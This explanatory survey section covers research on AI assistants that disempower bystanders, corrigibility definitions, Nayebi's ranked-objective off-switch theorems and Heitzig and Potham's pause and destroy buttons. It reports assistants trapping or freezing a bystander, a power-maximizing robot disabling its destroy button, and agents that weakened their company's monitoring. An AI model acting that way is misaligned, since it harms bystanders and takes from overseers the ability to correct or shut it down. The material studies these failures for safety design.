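### When helping one person disempowers another

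An assistant can reduce a bystander's power even when the user and the bystander aren't competing. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds that each contain an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and both can stand on the same goal square at once.

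The assistant doesn't know either person's goal and earns its reward only from the user's options. The researchers tried four measures of those options: an estimate of empowerment, the variation in where the user might end up, the number of squares the user could reach, and the uncertainty about the user's final position. In the four example grids, the bystander lost influence under all four measures.

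| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into the hallway, trapped the bystander and never pulled the box back |
| Only push boxes next to it | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without being in the grid itself | The bystander again lost influence |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

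In the first grid, the push would pass a reversibility check because the assistant could have pulled the box back, even though the bystander couldn't move it. The harm was also unnecessary, because the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside.

The second grid shows that limiting an assistant's abilities doesn't necessarily protect bystanders. When the assistant couldn't pull, it was less useful and couldn't undo some of its mistakes.

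#### How often it happens

Yang and colleagues created 110 versions of the first grid by moving the goal and a key that each person needs to reach it. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from blocking the way with the box. The harm occurred even when the two people had different goals, so the layout caused it rather than a conflict over the same goal.

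These versions all have the same walls and starting positions, so 96 percent is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary buildings. A later version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds 400 randomly generated layouts. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of them, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

The program that generates the random layouts blocks the user in with boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander has a lot to lose. The rates show that the problem isn't limited to a few handmade grids, but such situations may be less common in homes and hospitals. The same team ran the larger test, so it isn't an independent replication.

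The later version includes a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander compared with a reference assistant. Suppose the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense at least $\eta$ more times than the reference does. Each costs the bystander at least $\delta_B$, and everything else the assistant does differently gives back at most $\epsilon$. The bystander is worse off overall if

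$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon.$$

With ten extra harmful actions at 0.3 bits each, the bystander loses at least 3 bits, so gains of 2 bits elsewhere wouldn't be enough. A designer can use this simple accounting to decide what to measure, but not to predict when training will produce an assistant that chooses such actions.

#### Rewarding the assistant for both people's options

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and had no significant effect in the rest. The researchers had expected this simple change to work less well.

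But the user's reward was significantly lower than with the original assistant. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure, since an assistant that gives up some of its user's benefit to protect others may fit society's values better. A company selling assistants might consider it a failure, because the user chooses which assistant to buy.

Including bystanders is also harder in practice than in a grid with two people. The assistant needs to know what each bystander can do, and a hospital corridor may contain dozens of patients, visitors and staff. Yang and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with some knowledge of people's goals or of social norms, such as not blocking a corridor.

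Heitzig and Potham also mention that an assistant could serve its user but be barred from actions expected to reduce the population's power. This limit could miss the harm in Yang and colleagues' grids, because the user starts out trapped. If the user rises from 0 to 2 bits while the bystander falls from 2 bits to 1, the population score at $\xi = 1$ improves from −0.32 to 0.42, so the action is allowed. Freeing the user without harming the bystander would score 1. An assistant that maximized the score would have a reason to look for that action, but the limit doesn't require it to. Heitzig and Potham's grid experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test either approach.

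### Who counts

All these rules need a list of people, and leaving someone off can make an agent look better. Two people with 1 bit each have a population score of 0. If the designer removes one of them from the list, the score rises to 1, although nobody's situation has changed. So the list has to stay the same for every action being compared. The company operating the agent also has a reason to keep the list short. Heitzig and Potham expect very large settings to raise questions about who counts as human and how to compare populations of different sizes. Even the clinic has to decide whether to count its patients, their relatives and the pharmacist.

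#### People who never agreed to the agent

A user can consent to an agent's mistakes, but the agent's actions also affect people who had no say. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies for a company. An order can change a competitor's revenue and, if the product matters for safety, the risks workers face.

Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. The usual remedies are liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards, and regulation, which restricts what they may do beforehand. Liability requires someone to trace the harm to a particular decision, so the operator has to keep records that connect the two. Agents can also repeat an error quickly, so one that misreads a page may place dozens of bad orders before anyone notices, where a clerk may place only one.

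Outsiders often have no way to use such records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did. A system may give its user a stop button and the public a complaints form without connecting either to the action that caused the harm. A patient who complains to the clinic about a wrong prescription would need a reference number or some other way to identify the edit that caused it.

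#### People who want to harm others

A measure that counts everyone's options also counts options to hurt people. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because the victim's loss would lower the population score. How reluctant it is depends on $\xi$ and on the probability it assigns to the harm.

Suppose the woman and her lodger each have 2 bits of power, and the robot could give the lodger a master key that raises his power to 3 bits. He might also use the key to lock her in her room, which would reduce her power to zero. If the robot considers only this decision and averages the sum inside the formula over the possible outcomes, then at $\xi = 1$ it hands over the key when the chance that he locks her in is below about 17 percent. At $\xi = 3$, the limit falls to about 1.4 percent.

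Most people would not accept a 10 percent chance of imprisonment just so the lodger could open a few more doors. A higher $\xi$ helps, but the score still counts his freedom to lock her in as a benefit to weigh against the harm. If "keep her locked in" is on his list of goals, being able to attain it adds to his power.

A designer could leave such goals out or give them a negative weight. Alamdari and colleagues suggest something similar for a deer that wants to eat the plants in a vegetable garden, which the agent might fence off. But the agent in their example acts on its own dislike of what the deer would do. An agent that treated people this way could take away any option it disapproved of. Laws against assault or false imprisonment are a better starting point, because the people they restrict can challenge them in court. Where the law doesn't settle the matter, someone other than the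 agent has to decide which options the agent may refuse to protect, and the people it restricts need a way to appeal.

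## Keeping people able to correct the AI itself

A measure of people's options can leave out one of their goals or rest on a wrong prediction of what they would do. People then need to be able to change the agent as well as its results, so another approach protects their control over the AI. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them. An AI that allowed correction but manipulated its overseers could persuade them to make only the corrections it preferred.

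Definitions differ in detail, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares several. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, wanted agents that tolerate or help with attempts to alter them, don't deceive their programmers and tend to repair broken safety measures. Under Elliott Thornley's narrower definition, an agent shuts down when someone presses a button and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing the press, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. If the clinic's agent noticed that it was corrupting records and asked the staff to switch it off, it would violate Thornley's definition but not the revised one.

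Corrigibility is harder to explain in an agent that could easily resist correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a corrigible superintelligent agent as one that "accepts constraints it could overcome". The agent might accept them because it values doing so, but that requires giving an AI the right values, which is the original problem. Technical barriers might work regardless of the agent's capability, but nobody has demonstrated any that would. The agent might also conclude for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

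### Neither kind of control guarantees the other

Turner imagines an AI that hurts one random person each day and otherwise does nothing. It is corrigible, because it never stops anyone from switching it off or modifying it. But correcting it doesn't help the people it has already hurt.

An AI can also refuse correction without limiting what people can do. In another of Turner's examples, an AI hides, pays people back for the little energy it uses and destroys itself once they have built a better AI. Nobody can correct it, but it passes the test of non-obstruction because switching it on leaves nobody worse off. Turner still wants AIs to be correctable in practice, because designers can rarely be sure beforehand that an AI will be this harmless.

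People may be able to correct a fast AI in principle, but not in time. Suppose the agent edits 600 records an hour, and after three hours the receptionist discovers that it has been using the wrong units for doses. Stopping it protects the remaining records but doesn't repair the 1,800 it has already edited.

Stopping the agent can make its changes harder to repair, for example if closing its account also removes the staff's only export key. It would be safer to halt new edits while keeping the account, logs and saved copies available. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, especially when their actions are irreversible. It adds that close oversight can take away much of the benefit of using an agent that works on its own.

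#### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly technical in cases involving agents. In cases of economic, societal and informational harm, it was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop. These figures don't show how often attempts to stop an AI succeed, because an AI that someone stops early may never cause a recorded incident.

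When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could have switched them off but didn't know they were responsible. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could defend only its own systems. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### Ranking control above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an assistant that puts human control ahead of its task. In the simplest version, a one-round game, the assistant can propose an action and wait for a person's approval, disable the off switch and act at once, or shut itself down. The assistant and the person each see only part of the situation.

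An ordinary reward doesn't reliably make the assistant accept shutdown. If being shut down is worth zero and carrying on is worth more, the assistant gets more reward by carrying on, even if that reward is wrong and people regard the result as a catastrophe. Nayebi's assistant instead has five objectives, ranked from most to least important.

| Objective | How the assistant scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
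| Access to the switch | Loses points if it changes the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Loses points for the average change in a set of measures that the designer chooses |
| The task | Between $-B$ and $B$, depending on how useful the result is |

The total score is $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, where $U_i$ is the score on objective $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight. The weights must fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and satisfy

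$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $|c_{min}|$ is the smallest impact that counts.

Suppose $B$ is 1 and $|c_{min}|$ is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet all the conditions. An assistant that acts without approval loses 68 points on deference. It can gain at most 44 points on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 2 on the task, a total of 67. It can't gain anything on the second objective, because waiting doesn't disturb the switch. Waiting therefore scores higher, however useful the task is.

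The same ranking can make the assistant useless. The smallest impact that counts lowers the score by $0.1 \times 21 = 2.1$ points, which is more than the difference between the worst and best results on the task, so the assistant would rather fail completely than cause that impact. Moving a clinic's records could easily change several measures by more than this. Nayebi suggests that designers could ignore impacts below a chosen threshold, but they would then have to decide which losses are small enough to ignore.

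#### What the theorems prove

The first theorem covers the one-round game. An assistant that maximizes its total score always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact. This holds even if the person often gives the wrong answer, because the assistant earns its points for waiting whatever the answer is.

A real assistant would have to learn the objectives from data and would make errors. Nayebi proves that its chance of breaking one of the rules is at most

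$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ combines errors in the learned scores with errors in planning, and the three Δs are the margins by which the weights meet the conditions. In the example, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the multiplier is about 11. Keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.0009, in a system where acting without approval costs 68 points. The theorem also limits the largest error in any situation, which is much harder to establish than a low average error. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because errors in the total would grow tenfold too.

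Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and requires every agent that the assistant creates to inherit the same five objectives. This addresses Armstrong's example of an agent that builds an unrestricted helper, provided the helper counts as an agent. The requirement doesn't cover objects that can't have objectives, such as a boulder.

But the theorem's conditions are very restrictive. Each margin must exceed

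$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big).$$

The third margin is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than four times $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, meaning each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before. An agent with a γ of 0.99 is far outside this range. The bound on failure also contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds and, at a γ of 0.09, is about 17,000 after five rounds.

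Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the assistant breaks none of its rules, the chance that the meter ever passes $\lambda$ in $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For a $\lambda$ of 0.9 and 100 rounds, this only guarantees that the chance is at most 99.6 percent.

The proofs show that suitable weights can make obedience take priority over a task, but they don't give a useful failure rate for an agent that works at a clinic for months. The 2025 preprint calls the design "implementable" and suggests ways to estimate each objective in a language model. In the more cautious 2026 published version, Nayebi describes it as a complete formal solution for the off-switch game, but not a ready-made one for current language models.

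Hackers could also overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could also determine whether any given program will ever stop running, which is known to be impossible. Checking an agent for a limited number of steps is feasible, but finding no violation in those steps doesn't rule out a later one.

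#### Correctable does not mean beneficial

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. An assistant can obey every shutdown order and still do harm on average, or do good on average while resisting shutdown. The proof that this design benefits people in the one-round game therefore needs two further assumptions.

The first condition, called vigilance, is that the person always switches the assistant off when what she knows implies that stopping is better. To do this, she needs to understand the proposal and judge its likely effects correctly. Someone who approves dozens of requests without reading them doesn't meet this condition, and neither does someone who has lost the skill to check the work. The design rewards waiting for approval every time, so it could produce many requests.

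People can fail to press even an obvious stop button. Perez describes a man who was caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The danger was visible and anyone could use the button, whereas an AI's overseer may have to recognize that a database command is harmful.

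The second assumption, called caution, is that shutting the assistant down at the start does no harm on average. This is reasonable before the clinic's agent has begun moving the records. But if it has moved half of them, switching it off could leave the staff searching two incomplete systems.

#### Whose abilities the low-impact objective measures

In the original version of attainable utility preservation, every auxiliary goal measures how well the acting agent could do. Nayebi lets the designer choose measures that describe the world more generally, such as whether the clinic's staff can restore the old records in two days. But the proofs don't require such a measure, so they don't guarantee that people will keep any particular option apart from the off switch.

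One of Nayebi's examples does consider what others can do. It measures the highest chance that the assistant ends up switched off within $k$ steps while the assistant itself does nothing:

$$u(S;k) = \max_{\pi_{env}} \Pr\big(\text{assistant off within } k \text{ steps} \mid S, \pi_{env}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the state and $\pi_{env}$ is a policy for everything in the surroundings, including people. Because of the maximum, the measure reflects the ability of whoever is best placed to reach the switch, so it can still be 1 if the supplier can switch off the clinic's agent but the staff can't. It also assumes that people find the best way to reach the switch, much as relative reachability assumes that the agent finds its best policy.

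The assistant uses its own beliefs to calculate how each measure would change. If it wrongly believes the clinic has a second backup, it may calculate no loss from deleting the first. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate what would have happened without the assistant. This would help with part of the problem, but someone would also have to check the assistant's prediction of its action's effects.

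The objective penalizes gains as well as losses, so if the staff have never had access to an off switch, giving them access counts as an impact. The assistant therefore has a reason not to improve their access.

Another suggested measure penalizes the assistant for changing its own objectives or getting people to change them. This discourages it from talking its overseers into giving it easier goals, but could also discourage it from reporting a flaw that people would want to fix. The truthfulness objective doesn't prevent this, because an assistant can fully satisfy it by staying silent. Soares and colleagues wanted agents that help repair safety measures, which requires more than avoiding false statements.

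### A pause button and a destroy button

Nayebi builds respect for the off switch into the agent's objectives. Heitzig and Potham ask whether an agent that only maximizes human power would respect it without that. Their Proposition 10 describes a person who has more power when a robot is helping. The robot can enable or disable two buttons: one pauses it, which the person can undo, and the other destroys it permanently. Each working button gives the person one more unit of power, because they can choose whether to use it.

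For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button. It keeps the pause button working unless it expects people to press either button too often or they depend on it too much. The reasoning is simplest for pausing. Suppose the robot expects people to pause it for a share $p$ of the time, and its help is worth $d$ units of power. When people have a great deal of power with or without the robot, it keeps the pause button working if

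$$\gamma\, p\, d < 1.$$

The left side is the expected loss of help during pauses, and the right side is the value of being able to pause.

In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the person has 100 units of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γ is 0.99. The robot keeps the pause button if it expects to be paused less than about one eleventh of the time. If it expects to be paused 5 percent of the time, it also keeps the destroy button only when the chance of someone pressing that button at each step is below about 0.1 percent. Destruction counts for much more than a pause because the person permanently loses both the robot's help and the choice of whether to pause it.

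#### The buttons in the clinic

The appendix's calculation raises power to an exponent, as if it were a number of goals. The paper's main formulas measure power in bits, so the cost of losing help grows exponentially with $d$. With one person, $\xi\eta$ set to 1 and each button worth one bit, those formulas give

$$\gamma\, p\,\big(2^d - 1\big) < 1.$$

Here $\eta$ is the extra weight the robot gives to times when people have little power, just as $\xi$ is the extra weight it gives to people who have little power.

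When an agent did everything for the clinic's staff, they had 1.70 bits of power with it and −1.47 bits without it. When the agent trained them instead, they had 1.36 bits with its help and 0.97 bits without it. In the table, the staff count as one person and γ is 0.99. The figures for the destroy button also rest on the assumption that the staff pause the agent 5 percent of the time.

| What the agent allows | Agent does everything | Agent trains the staff |
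|---|---|---|
| A working pause button | If it expects to be paused less than 12.6% of the time | However often they pause it |
| A working destroy button as well | If the chance of a press at each step is below about 0.04% | If that chance is below about 0.3% |

The agent is less willing to let people stop it when they depend on it. In this example, training the staff removes the agent's reason to disable the pause button, but not its reason to disable the destroy button. If the agent were destroyed, even a well-trained staff would permanently lose some help and the choices that the buttons gave them.

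#### Protection or resistance?

Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power by the paper's measure. The robot's behaviour can be seen as protecting people who rely on it. If a robot is keeping someone's breathing machine running, a visitor shouldn't be able to destroy the robot by carelessly pressing a button. A pause that people can end is safer. Most hospitals would also restrict who can permanently remove such equipment.

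Even a temporary stop can affect many people who had no say in it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By 1 July, it had restored worldwide access to the public model. People who depended on either model lost its help while it was unavailable.

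But Proposition 10 is also a reason not to use the power measure alone. It assumes that the robot's help is beneficial, and the robot itself would estimate how beneficial. A robot that was doing harm but believed it was helping would disable the destroy button when people most needed it. Frequent pauses often mean that something is wrong, yet they give the robot a stronger reason to disable the pause button.

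Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan for its own failure or corruption. This could weaken these incentives, but Proposition 10 doesn't include it. A more direct solution is to keep both buttons outside the robot's control. A hospital could protect patients by requiring two authorized people to press the destroy button and having a replacement ready. The robot could then advise them against pressing it but not overrule them.

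### What current rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people responsible for oversight must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

These rules do not apply yet. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that only tidies a clinic's records might not count as high-risk.

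Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what overseers must be able to do, and the organization using the system chooses those overseers. If a bank's system rejects a loan application, an overseer must be able to reverse the rejection, but the applicant doesn't get that power. Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. This could help them notice a mistake, but they would still need someone else to correct it.

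Reversing an output also doesn't always undo its consequences. If the applicant has already lost the house she wanted to buy, changing the bank's records won't get it back.

Other laws and guidelines are often less specific. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. Without a rule on what to preserve, an operator could obey an order to stop an agent but still delete the logs and saved copies that people need to repair the damage.

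The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to undermine legitimate human oversight. A model may object to being corrected, retrained or shut down, but shouldn't resist through deception or sabotage. The constitution also asks for particular care before destructive actions, because that is when stopping to ask a human is most likely to be worth the delay. It mainly protects oversight by Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and their users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes.

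In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. It asks agents to limit side effects on users and other people, and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them.

Neither document requires an agent to check whether outsiders could reverse its actions themselves. If a car rental firm's agent cancels a customer's booking by mistake, the customer still depends on the firm to correct the agent and restore the booking.
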